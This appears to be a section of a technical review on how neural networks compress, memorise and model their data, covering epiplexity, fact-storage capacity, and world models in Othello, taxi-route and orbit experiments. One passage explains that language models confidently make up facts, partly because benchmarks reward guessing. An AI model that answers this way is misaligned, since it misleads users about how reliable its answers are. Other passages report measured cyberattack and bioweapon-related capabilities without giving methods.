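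For example, if the loss falls steadily from 1 bit per example to 0.2 bits over 10,000 examples, the area is 4,000 bits. This estimates the epiplexity, and the remaining 0.2 bits per example are the time-bounded entropy. If the labels are random, the loss on unseen examples never falls, so the area is zero, even if the network could memorise the labels through repeated training. A very simple pattern also gives a small area, because the loss falls almost at once.

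This method is quick but not rigorous. A stricter method trains a second network, the student, on examples generated by the first, the teacher. At each step, Finzi and colleagues count the extra bits the student needs because its predictions differ from the teacher's. Anyone with those bits and the training program could reproduce the student, so the total is the length of an actual description of it. The stricter method takes two to ten times as long and usually gives an estimate several times smaller, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

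Both methods are too slow to guide a network's training step by step, as *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) develops faster estimates for choosing training data.

Finzi and colleagues tested the measure on three of the 256 simplest cellular automata. They trained transformers of various sizes to take a row of 64 cells and predict its state 48 steps later, and estimated both quantities for 100 million predicted cells.

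| Rule | What happens to the row | How the transformers did | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The whole pattern moves sideways | Solved it quickly | Low | Low |
| 30 | The cells become thoroughly jumbled | Made no progress | As high as possible | Low |
| 54 | Recurring shapes move and collide | Improved slowly throughout training | Medium | High |

All three rules are equally short, since each is a table of eight entries, but a network can learn very different amounts of structure from their outputs. The length of a rule is therefore a poor guide to how much a network can learn from its output.

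### How structure depends on the observer

Rule 30 looked random only because the transformers had to produce the final row directly. A short program that applies the rule step by step would predict every cell correctly after 64 × 48 = 3,072 simple updates.

Finzi and colleagues tried something similar with rule 54. They ran it for 64 steps and trained some transformers to predict every fourth row up to the last, and others to predict only the last row. With little computing power, the first group did worse than the second, which had to learn more and more about the moving shapes. Above a certain amount of computing power, the first group suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. These transformers had probably learned to apply the short rule repeatedly, so they didn't need a catalogue of shapes. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be unusual in natural data,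 where more computation normally reveals more structure.

The direction of prediction also matters, as it does with one-way functions. Transformers learned to predict the result of eight steps of rule 30 as well as is theoretically possible, but they fell short when they had to work out the starting row from the result. Finzi and colleagues also trained transformers on five billion characters of chess records, some with each game's moves before the final position and others with the position first. Putting the position first made the records harder to predict, and so more random, but it also gave them more structure, as measured by epiplexity, presumably because inferring the moves requires a better understanding of the board. After further training, a network that had seen the position first was also better at judging which side was ahead.

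Chaotic systems are also unpredictable in detail but have statistics that an observer can learn. The Lorenz system is a set of three equations, originally a simplified model of air currents, in which small errors grow exponentially. An observer who knows the starting point to ten binary digits loses about 1.4 of them each time the errors grow by a factor of e (about 2.7), and has none left after seven such periods. Finzi and colleagues trained a language model to predict the system's state after 30 periods. Knowing the starting point made almost no difference to the model's accuracy, but the model still learned the butterfly-shaped region where the system spends its time and how often the system visits each part. Similarly, we can predict that summer will be warmer than winter even though we can't forecast the weather on a particular day next year. Good pseudorandom output, by contrast, has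 no learnable statistics beyond those of a fair coin.

What counts as pseudorandom may also change as people discover new attacks. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru found a way to recover a secret key of SIKE, an encryption scheme that had survived years of expert review, in about an hour on a single processor core. If the methods tried so far have failed to find a pattern, that is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

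### What an agent can still do

A robot that has to predict whether the pseudorandom door will open for a new pattern will be right half the time, unless its builder gave it the key, in which case it will always be right. Richens and colleagues compare an agent with the best possible policy, which here has the key built in. No efficient learner can therefore meet their standard for goals like this one if the permitted failure rate is below one half. Their theorem still holds because it applies only to agents that meet the standard, but it therefore doesn't cover the agents that could learn in this environment.

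Such an agent may still do well at other goals, including some that involve the door. If the same 50 patterns keep coming up, the robot can store them and the door's responses in about 5,000 bits. If it can see the door, it doesn't need to predict the response because it can look each time the lamps change. Similarly, an agent that needs a password cannot work it out but can store it or ask for it.

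The robot can also hedge. Suppose it takes one minute to reach the vault door and another to pass through to its destination. If the door is shut, the robot has to walk back for a minute and take the long way round, which takes R minutes. Trying the door first therefore takes 2 minutes half the time and 2 + R minutes the other half, for an average of 2 + R/2. The robot should try the door whenever the long way takes more than four minutes. This policy is as good as any that an efficient learner could find for new patterns, and the robot only needs to know that the door opens half the time.

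## Arbitrary facts, which models have to memorise

A lot of ordinary knowledge, such as birthdays, place names and most of the details of history, can't be worked out from anything else. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call such facts arbitrary, since no rule determines whether they are true. People can work out 572 + 389 without having seen the sum before, but they can only guess a colleague's birthday until they are told it. An agent has to store arbitrary facts or look them up, and by the counting argument it usually can't compress a long list of them much.

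### Two views of what knowledge consists of

John David Pressman, a writer on AI who posts as jdp, thinks most of what a language model stores is arbitrary detail about our particular history. In his view, mathematics is highly compressible and anyone who reasons well enough will arrive at it, but biology and history are endlessly detailed, and nobody could reconstruct a deleted part from the rest.

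Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, has stressed that the most powerful knowledge is compact. In a 2008 essay, he claimed that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would consider general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He argued that the laws of physics are short, and that people need so much data to find them only because they use it inefficiently.

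The webcam example is less convincing than the general point. For a falling apple, general relativity and Newton's theory differ by about one part in a billion, or a nanometre over a one-metre fall, which no webcam could detect. Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be among the candidates. That is plausible for a reasoner with unlimited computing power, which could list every short theory before it saw anything. Real learners have to search, and the pseudorandom vault door shows that a short rule can be impossible to find. Pressman was himself puzzled that video generators so often broke the laws of motion, given how short those laws are.

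Even a perfect physicist could not learn the name of the nearest village from the video. Pressman and Yudkowsky could therefore both be right, because they are mostly talking about different kinds of knowledge. They disagree about how much each kind matters for capability.

### How many facts fit in a network

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks on randomly generated facts, such as the birthdays of invented people. Because the facts were random, the researchers knew how many bits they contained. The networks could store at most about two bits per weight, even after the researchers rounded each weight to eight bits.

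In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on random text. Each sequence had 64 tokens (the units of text that language models process). Each token was chosen from 2,048 possibilities and so carried 11 bits, which made 704 bits per sequence. After training, they calculated how many bits it would take to record the sequences with the network's help, and counted the bits saved as memorised. As they added sequences, the number of memorised bits rose until it reached a limit that depended on the size of the network. A network with 6.9 million weights stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 full sequences. The average was about 3.6 bits per weight. Using 32 bits instead of 16 to record each weight raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

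The number of bits a model can memorise per weight depends on the network and the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits per weight for small transformers that memorised random labels, although their capacity again grew in proportion to their size.

A birthday, without the year, contains log₂ 365, or about 8.5, bits of information. The table shows how many birthdays a network with seven billion weights, which is small by current standards, could hold if it stored nothing else.

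| Source of the estimate | What the networks memorised | Bits per weight | Birthdays in seven billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences of tokens | 3.6 | 3.0 billion |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented facts | 2 | 1.6 billion |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 | 0.6 billion |

At two bits per weight, storing the birthdays of all 8.2 billion people alive would take about 35 billion weights, assuming each person had a number to look them up by. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that seven billion weights could hold more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Real models hold far fewer facts than this, because they need weights for other things and because Allen-Zhu and Li's networks reached two bits per weight only after training on each fact about a thousand times. Another team estimated that memorising every fact in Wikidata,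 a public database, would take about a trillion weights and a hundred passes through the data.

Morris and colleagues also trained networks on real text. With small datasets, the networks memorised individual passages. Once a dataset contained more information than a network could hold, the network began to do better on new text, perhaps because it had to save space by using patterns that many passages share. Modern language models are trained on far more information than they can hold. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with eight billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens can hold about one bit per 500 tokens, so it can summarise the patterns but has to leave out most of the arbitrary facts.

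### Measuring a model by what it remembers

If arbitrary facts can't be compressed, the number of them that a model recalls should indicate its size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested this with 1,400 questions on facts ranging from well known to very obscure. Many were about the founding year of an institution or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. Across 93 models of public size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) similarly finds that how well 19 open models recall popular texts depends mainly on their size.

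Part of Li's correlation comes from the choice of questions. Li graded their difficulty with six models of increasing size, and dropped any question that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. The size estimates are also rough, with a 90% range of about a factor of three in either direction. For GPT-5.5, whose size OpenAI has not published, the range is 1.5 to 15 trillion weights. A model that declines to answer looks smaller than it is. The method estimates that Claude Opus 4.8 is about a quarter of the size of Opus 4.5, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals by Opus 4.8.

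The scores may also miss facts that a model has stored but can't easily retrieve. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) argues that recall is a bigger obstacle than storage, and distinguishes facts that a model recalls directly from those it recalls only after reasoning. In Li's tests, reasoning before answering raised scores by 2.3 points on average, though it lowered them for some models.

Li's comparison of older and newer models is a more direct test of the two views. Earlier research on general benchmarks found that the model size needed for a given score halves about every three and a half months, so a model with seven billion weights in 2026 can match one with 70 billion from 2023. If factual recall had improved as fast, recall scores for models of a given size would have risen by 1.3 percentage points a month. Among 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, these scores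 rose by about 0.1 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

This is good evidence that reasoning skills and arbitrary facts behave differently when engineers try to fit them into fewer weights. It also gives some support to Pressman's claim about what fills a model. If seven billion weights are enough for skills that used to take 70 billion, the larger model didn't need most of its weights for those skills. But it may have used the extra weights inefficiently rather than to store facts, and Li did not measure what share of the weights stores facts.

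### Why rare cases matter

An agent could save memory by ignoring facts that rarely come up. Suppose the robot delivers letters to 550 people and has to learn from past deliveries which of the 100 rooms each person works in. Fifty people each get 1% of the letters, and the other 500 each get 0.1%. After 1,000 letters, about 184 of the 500 will have received no letters, another 184 exactly one, and the rest more than one.

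If the robot doesn't memorise where those single letters went, it will misdeliver nearly all later post for those 184 people, who receive 18.4% of all the post. Each of them receives very little, but together they receive as much as 18 of the busiest people.

Vitaly Feldman (2019) proves a general version of this argument in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*. By his definition, a learner has memorised an example's label if it gives that label after training on the example but probably would not have otherwise. Many collections of images and text have a long tail of rare cases that together make up a large share of the data. Feldman shows that a learner can come close to the best possible accuracy on such data only if it memorises the labels of cases it has seen only once.

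The learner can't pick out only the useful cases because, as the review *SoK* (2023) points out, a useful rare example looks the same as a mislabelled one. If one of the 184 letters went to the wrong room, the robot will memorise the mistake, but memorising is still useful as long as most of its records are right.

Gavin Brown and colleagues proved a stronger result in 2021. For some tasks, any sufficiently accurate learner must store nearly all the information in many of its examples, even though most of it turns out to be irrelevant. For example, each person might have a seal with a random pattern of 10,000 squares. The robot sees the seal once, then later sees the first part of the pattern, up to an unpredictable point, and has to supply the next square. It will need only one square but has to remember all 10,000 because it can't know which. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization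 and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, notes that it is unclear how closely theoretical settings like these resemble typical datasets. An agent that knows in advance which details will matter, like the robot that ignores its wallpaper, can still discard the rest.

Memorised facts can also be useful in new combinations, as *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues. If the robot has learned from one letter where an engineer works, and from another that she repairs the lift, it can take a broken lift part to the right room even if it has never seen such an errand.

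### Why models make facts up

In the post example, 18.4% of future letters will be for people who have never had one. That is also the share of past letters whose recipient had only one. Alan Turing and I. J. Good discovered that these two shares are nearly equal in general. Someone who gets a share p of the letters has a probability of np(1 − p)^(n−1) of appearing exactly once among n letters, so on average they add p(1 − p)^(n−1) to the share of letters whose recipient appears only once. On average they add p(1 − p)^n to the share of future letters for new people, which is almost the same when p is small, so the totals over all recipients are also close.

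Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this to explain why language models confidently state falsehoods. Suppose that 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear only once. Then about 20% of birthday questions from the same source will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. If the model answers those questions anyway, it will get nearly all of them wrong, because a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. A larger network would not help, because the birthdays are not in its training data. Kalai and Vempala had already shown that a well-calibrated model will make such errors even under ideal conditions.

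The limit doesn't apply to a model that can say it doesn't know. The robot could return letters with unfamiliar names to the front desk, which would avoid mistakes but leave those letters undelivered. Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess partly because most benchmarks reward it. A right answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so a guess can only help. They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. If t is 0.75, a mistake loses three points, so answering is worthwhile only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

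Abstaining takes memory too, because the robot has to recognise which names are new. A method that spots 99% of unfamiliar names without rejecting any familiar ones needs at least log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits per familiar name. Storing which of the 100 rooms a person works in takes the same amount.

### Removing facts from the training data

One way to test Pressman's claim that deleted details don't grow back is to train a model without any text on a subject and see whether it can work out the answers from everything else. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that might help someone make a weapon, training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Their stricter filter removed any document with at least two terms from a list, which was 8% to 9% of the total.

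The researchers tested the models on questions about the removed subject, using a stricter version of a multiple-choice test to keep test-taking tricks from raising the scores. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer was correct 46% of the time, while random guessing was correct 25% of the time. In the stricter version, the models never saw the options together, and the researchers compared how likely each model considered each answer on its own. The filtered models did no better than chance, although their scores on other subjects did not noticeably fall. Further training on 305 million tokens about the removed subject restored less of this knowledge in the filtered models than in models that had learned the material and then been trained to suppress it.

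Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had a very different result when it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, and a version trained with that material solved 90.5%. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

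The experiments differ in almost every respect, so they don't establish that hacking skill returns and biological facts don't. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training, so some of the knowledge may have come from K3. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, adds that the company removed security material only from two later stages of training, and describes what the model could see during the test.

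| | O'Brien and colleagues | Moonshot AI |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | 6.9 billion weights | About 2.8 trillion weights |
| Training stages with material removed | All | Later stages only |
| Closely related material that remained | Biology without the listed terms | General programming |
| What the test required | Facts from memory | Working attacks, with the source code and a hint supplied |
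| Score after the removal | No better than chance | 81%, compared with 90.5% without the removal |

The additional training improved the model's programming in general, so the increase from 33.3% to 81% doesn't show that the model rebuilt what Moonshot had removed. The better comparison, between 90.5% and 81%, shows that the removed material made only a modest difference to a model that had probably already seen similar material. The test also supplied many of the arbitrary facts, since the source code shows exactly how the program works.

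O'Brien and colleagues' experiment is a cleaner test of whether models can recover removed facts, because their filter covered all of training. But their models were weak even for 2025. A much stronger reasoner might infer some of the missing answers from the biology that remained, since some facts about a virus are less arbitrary than a birthday. The two methods would be easier to compare if someone trained a large model from scratch without any security material, then tested its recall of facts and its ability to carry out attacks when given the source code.

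### Keeping facts outside the network

An agent that can search doesn't need to store most arbitrary facts in its weights. It can look them up, much as Brooks's robots looked at the world instead of remembering it. Usually, the model writes a search query, another program finds matching passages and adds them to the model's input, and the model answers from them. The weights only need to store how to search, read and judge whether a source is reliable.

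Ordinary storage also holds facts more efficiently than a network does. A file with the birthdays of everyone alive would take about nine gigabytes. A network that stored two bits of this information in each 16-bit weight would take about 70 gigabytes and far more work to update.

O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models 1,000 questions together with summaries of research papers that contained the answers, and the models did well. This shows that the models could understand and apply facts they had never learned, which is a weakness of filtering as a protection against misuse.

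*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) takes this further by training models on anonymised text, so that they learn the language but few facts about particular people and places. On one set of factual questions, a model with three billion weights scored 3.8% from memory, compared with 40.3% for one trained on ordinary text. When models were given passages to consult, anonymised training reduced the average gap between their confidence in their answers and their accuracy from 12.8 to 9.1 percentage points.

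An agent that looks facts up in a library could have a compact model in its weights, even though the agent and its library together have a very long description. But the agent still needs to know some of the facts itself. A medical assistant that has no knowledge of a rare disease may not search for it by name, and searching for the patient's symptoms may not find the right page. Searching also takes time, and the library may be wrong or unavailable. So it makes sense for an agent to memorise the facts it uses constantly or needs quickly, and enough about the rest to recognise when to look them up.

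## What trained networks have been found to contain

A network that predicts well might hold a compact model of its environment or many narrow rules that each cover a few cases. To find out which, researchers can examine the network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it works. They mostly study small artificial worlds such as board games and street maps, where they know what a correct model would contain.

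### Othello and narrow rules

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A new disc turns over every straight line of opposing discs between it and another disc of the player's own colour, and a move is legal only if it turns over at least one disc. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board. They could read the contents of each square from the network's activations with a probe, a small program trained to predict a chosen quantity from activations. When they changed the activations so that the probe's output showed a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to fit that board.

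The board represents the current state, but a world model in the narrower sense also needs to cover how each move changes the board. In 2024 another group found that Othello-GPT appears to work out these changes with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many separate rules about small parts of the board. For example, one rule might apply only when a disc has just landed on a particular square and the next two squares in one direction are occupied.

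A collection of narrow rules can be compact compared with a lookup table. A separate Othello rule for every combination of starting square, direction and number of discs to turn over would make 1,036 rules. That is much longer than the one-sentence general rule, but far shorter than a list of all possible games. The finding is therefore evidence against the claim that networks find the shortest description, but not against the weaker claim that they compress.

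### The Manhattan taxi network

The sharpest disagreement is about networks that learned to navigate Manhattan. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used records of taxi rides to generate routes on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets between them. Each route listed an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. One set of routes followed the shortest path, a second followed the shortest path after random changes that imitated traffic, and a third wandered at random. The networks learned to predict the next direction without access to the map.

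The network trained on shortest paths found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of origin and destination. The one trained on random walks chose a legal turn about 99% of the time. But legal moves can be weak evidence of a world model. Suppose Connect Four had seven columns of 1,000 spaces and was played until the board was full. A program that picked columns at random, with no information about the board, would make legal moves in more than 99% of positions, because columns would rarely be full.

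Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer sequences. If two routes end at the same intersection with the same destination, a network with a correct map should accept the same continuations after both. If the routes end at different places, it should accept some continuations after one that it rejects after the other. The random-walk network scored 50% on the first test but did almost perfectly on the second.

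Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that the network's routes implied. This map had streets that pointed in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. Occasional errors did not seem to explain this, because when they added random errors at the same rate to correct routes, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They also tested detours by replacing three-quarters of the network's choices with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability, and it then produced a valid route only 51% of the time. They concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the street map.

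### The map inside the network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a map in the activations of the same random-walk network. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many rides that passed through it and subtracted the average over all intersections. The difference is a direction in activation space that represents that intersection. By checking which intersection's average was closest to the current activations, they could locate the taxi with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections.

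Beckmann and colleagues then tested whether the network used this information. Suppose the taxi is just south of its destination, so it should go north. They subtracted the direction for the taxi's true position and added the one for an intersection just west of the destination. If the network relies on these directions, it should now go east. In 200 such tests, with various pairs of intersections, the network made the move that suited the false position 93% of the time. It made that move only 8% of the time when the edit used random intersections, and never without the edit.

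The network also represents where the streets lead, so it has a world model in the narrower sense. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted the direction for an intersection and then gave the network a move, the signal for the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 77% of streets. Another part of the network's activity indicates which way the destination lies. Removing it left the moves legal, but the taxi seldom reached distant destinations.

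The theorems showing that a world model can be recovered from an agent's choices assume that the agent succeeds often enough at its goals. When it doesn't, its behaviour can imply a nonsensical map even though it contains a good one, as happened with the taxi network.

A list of the streets would take fewer than 300,000 bits, at about 27 bits per street for its start, direction and end. The network has 1.5 billion weights, enough to store that list about 10,000 times at two bits per weight, so it is no evidence that training finds the shortest description. Even if the network has not compressed the map, it has compressed the rides enormously, since there are about 10^33 possible 99-move rides from a single starting point.

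### Errors from overlapping representations

The network represents the taxi's position compactly as it runs, and this causes some of its mistakes. Its activations at each layer consist of 1,600 numbers, so at most 1,600 directions could be at right angles to one another. But the network has 4,516 directions for intersections, and 90% of their variation lies within 244 dimensions. The directions therefore have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. The average angle between a direction and the one nearest to it is 48°, so a signal for one intersection also registers about two-thirds as strongly on the nearest direction.

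The correct intersection usually still has the strongest signal. Its signal weakens when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination, which is true of only 0.1% of positions in the training data. The noise from other intersections also grows as the ride gets longer. A wrong intersection can then become the most active, and the network outputs a turn that would be legal there but may be impossible at the taxi's actual location. Even when the correct intersection remains strongest, the others can contribute enough to cause an illegal turn.

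A lookup table with a separate entry for each intersection would not have this problem, because reading one entry doesn't partly activate another. Compact codes are often more vulnerable to noise. A computer could store the taxi's position as a 13-bit number, but 13 bits can represent only 8,192 numbers, so an error in one bit would often produce the number of another real intersection. Engineers guard against such errors by adding redundant bits, which makes the code longer.

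The network also tends to represent intersections that allow the same turns with similar directions. Its most likely mistakes are therefore the least harmful, because confusing two such intersections often doesn't affect whether the next move is legal, and the network can then recover its true position from its record of earlier ones.

Beckmann and colleagues tested their explanation by strengthening the signal for the correct intersection after every move. The share of rides with an illegal move fell from 8.5% to 2.7%, and successful rides in a version of the detour test rose from 63% to 72%. Weak position signals therefore cause many of the errors, but most detour failures remained after this change.

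Overlap alone also can't explain how often networks slip. Beckmann and colleagues trained a smaller network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. Its intersections were packed more tightly, with an average angle of 42°, but it slipped only a sixth as often as the large network. Apparently, a network can have a good deal of overlap and still slip rarely if the right signal stays strong.

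The new analysis also changes how to interpret the test that compared two routes to the same place. In all 146 pairs that Beckmann and colleagues examined, including 94 that failed the test, the network had located the taxi correctly after both routes. The failures came later, as the continuations led the taxi into unfamiliar situations. When the researchers lengthened the continuations without changing the first part of the ride, the average score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

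### How training data changes the map

The networks trained on shortest paths had much worse maps, as the table shows. The detour results come from Vafa and colleagues, and the others from Beckmann and colleagues.

| Training routes | Valid routes when 10% of turns are random detours | Intersections located with at least 90% accuracy | Streets whose next intersection a probe could identify | Typical error when steering by the internal compass |
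|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 8% | 12.7% | 23.5% | 26° |
| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | 3% | 17.1% | 12.2% | 23° |
| Random walks | 100% | 99.6% | 89.2% | 18° |

Averaging activations may understate what the first two networks contain, because Vafa and colleagues located the taxi more than 90% of the time with a different probe. Still, a network did not need a good map to succeed on a narrow range of tasks. The network that was best at finding shortest routes represented direction reasonably well but the streets poorly, and it failed almost completely when one turn in ten was a detour.

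Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello between a network trained on championship games and one trained on random legal games. When they forced unexpected moves, the first immediately began making illegal moves, while the second continued to play legally almost without error. Good players avoid most possible positions, so records of their games contain little information about what the rules allow in those positions.

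### Testing what a network learns next

Reading activations can show that information is present, but not how the network will use it on a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) introduced the inductive bias probe to test that use in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained a network further on a small dataset in which every answer depended only on the true state, looked at its answers to new inputs, and repeated this with many such datasets.

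For example, a robot might start in the first of five rooms along a corridor. The instructions "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both take it to the second room. The researchers give each room a random label, 0 or 1, and train the network on a few sequences of moves, each paired with the label of the room where it ends. If the network generalises by room, it should give the same label to any two sequences that end in the same room. Across many random labellings, it should also sometimes give different labels to sequences that end in different rooms.

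On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same room consistently and 0.68 for telling rooms apart. An LSTM, a recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In Othello, a transformer first trained to predict moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, no better than a transformer that started the new tasks with random weights, which scored 0.71. The networks tended to group positions by their legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board with exactly the right set of legal moves.

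This resembles how the taxi network groups intersections, though that network also keeps individual intersections distinct. A poor score on the inductive bias probe could therefore mean that the network has no record of the state, or that further training uses something else in its activations. The probe is better evidence of how a network will adapt than of everything it contains.

### Orbits and false laws of gravity

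In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on simulated orbits from ten million solar systems. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them.

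The network predicted forces in our own solar system poorly, even after it had trained on 1% of the true forces. In a larger test, Vafa and colleagues trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different laws, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A reference model that directly received the masses, positions and velocities produced the correct law every time.

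The network probably did not calculate the nested cosines in these formulas, because the search program always returns its best formula, even if no simple law describes the predictions. The reference model also had an important advantage. When a sun is much heavier than its planet, the planet's orbit hardly depends on the planet's own mass, but the force on it does. The network could infer that mass only from the sun's small movements, and its data rounded positions to about 0.014 of the Earth–Sun distance. Jupiter moves our Sun by only about a third of that. Some of the errors may therefore reflect missing information rather than a missing law, although this doesn't explain why the predictions failed to follow distance consistently.

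### Ellipses instead of forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the format of the data caused part of the failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own symbol. A network has to learn from examples that interval 3,000 is next to interval 3,001. Liu and colleagues tried to read the coordinates from the network's representations of these symbols and found that the large-scale layout was roughly right, but the details were so jumbled that a circular orbit looked like four fuzzy clouds.

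In smaller experiments, they found that doubling the number of intervals required a little more than twice as much data to get an equally good layout. When they used ordinary numbers instead of symbols, small errors accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training taught the network to correct such errors, and ordinary numbers then gave better predictions than symbols at every amount of data they tried.

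When Liu and colleagues gave the improved network 100 earlier positions, its activations contained an almost exact description of the planet's ellipse, including its length, width and orientation. This is the geometric approach of Johannes Kepler, who described the shape of planetary orbits decades before Newton explained it, so the network still had not learned Newton's approach. When they gave the network only two positions, a probe could read the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well.

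The second result follows partly from the task. Over a short time step, the next position is approximately twice the current position, minus the previous one, plus a term proportional to acceleration. In these simulations, acceleration and force are the same, so a network that predicts accurately from these two positions must calculate something close to the force.

The first result is more informative about compact models. The simulations left out the planets' pull on one another, so an ellipse is a complete and very short description of each orbit. The network had found a compact model, although not the one Vafa and colleagues were looking for. It also predicted more accurately than the network that used forces, because fitting a curve to many positions reduces the effect of noise. Newton's law would be more useful for a planet passing between two stars, but handling such cases did not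 improve the network's performance in training. Liu and colleagues expect a network that learned forces to generalise better to these cases, but have not shown that it does.

### When a preference for simple functions recovers the true variables

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, give a theory of when a network should represent the variables that generated its data. They use "world model" to mean a representation of these variables, so their result covers the current state, not the effects of actions.

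Suppose a room has a heater and a window, and a robot has two sensors. Sensor A reports whether the heater is on. Sensor B reports whether the heater and window match, meaning the heater is on and the window open, or the heater is off and the window shut. If yes is 1 and no is −1, sensor B gives the heater's value multiplied by the window's. The robot can then multiply A by B to find out whether the window is open.

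Any function of yes-or-no variables is a sum of products like this one, each multiplied by some number. The degree of the function is the number of variables in its largest product. The window's value has degree 2 in terms of the sensors, but degree 1 in terms of the true variables, the heater and the window. Zhang and colleagues add up the degrees of all the parts of a solution, and assume that the network finds the solution with the lowest total.

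With only one task, working out the true variables first never reduces the total complexity. To predict street noise, which depends on the window, the robot can multiply its two sensor readings directly, which has a complexity of 2. Recovering the heater and window first has a complexity of 1 + 2 = 3, and using the window's value adds 1, for a total of 4.

When the robot has many tasks, it can reuse work across them. Suppose it has to predict 100 different quantities that each depend only on the window. Multiplying the sensors separately for each one takes 200 steps, while recovering the true variables once and then using them takes 3 + 100 = 103. But if the 100 quantities all depended on whether the heater and window matched, using sensor B directly would take 100 steps, while going through the true variables would take 203.

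Which variables the robot should represent therefore depends on its tasks. Zhang and colleagues prove that if all possible tasks are equally likely, every representation that keeps all the information scores the same on average. This is another no-free-lunch result. To break the tie, they draw tasks in two stages. First they choose a maximum degree at random, giving every degree some chance, and then they choose a random function of the true variables up to that degree. This makes simple tasks more likely, and even a slight tendency towards them is enough. As the number of tasks grows, the best-scoring solution recovers the true variables exactly, except that it may list them in a different order or swap yes and no.

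The theorem gives a good reason to expect broad training to produce better representations than narrow training. It also fits the orbit experiment, where the network could predict positions without calculating forces. But it assumes that training finds the simplest solution, which gradient descent is not guaranteed to do. It also assumes that the observations fully determine the true variables, and that some tasks require the network to output one of those variables directly. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the last condition is often unnecessary.

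The result also depends on the network's architecture. If a network's components make functions other than those governing the data easier to represent, the simplest solution may scramble the true variables. In a small experiment on moving and colliding objects, Zhang and colleagues replaced some of a transformer's usual units with ones that output their input or its square. Both versions fitted the training data almost perfectly, but the modified one made smaller errors with unfamiliar speeds and sizes. This is encouraging, though the laws of motion in the test were unusually well suited to squares.

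### Restating a network for people

Even if a network contains a compact model, researchers may not be able to restate it briefly. The taxi network tracks its position on a map, favours legal turns and uses a compass to choose among them. That summary explains how the network works, but anyone who wanted to reproduce its routes would also need the map, which takes hundreds of thousands of bits. A full account of a language model would similarly have to include all the facts it has memorised, and by the counting argument most of those have no short description.

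Apart from the facts it stores, a network's mechanism might still have a short description. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe the hope of reading a network like a computer program, in which each part has the same role wherever it appears. They explain that superposition makes this hard even when every representation is readable. Representations share a limited space, so the weights can seem to connect two concepts strongly even if the concepts never appear together in real text. Such connections have no useful function, and researchers would need to identify and remove them before they could read the underlying program.

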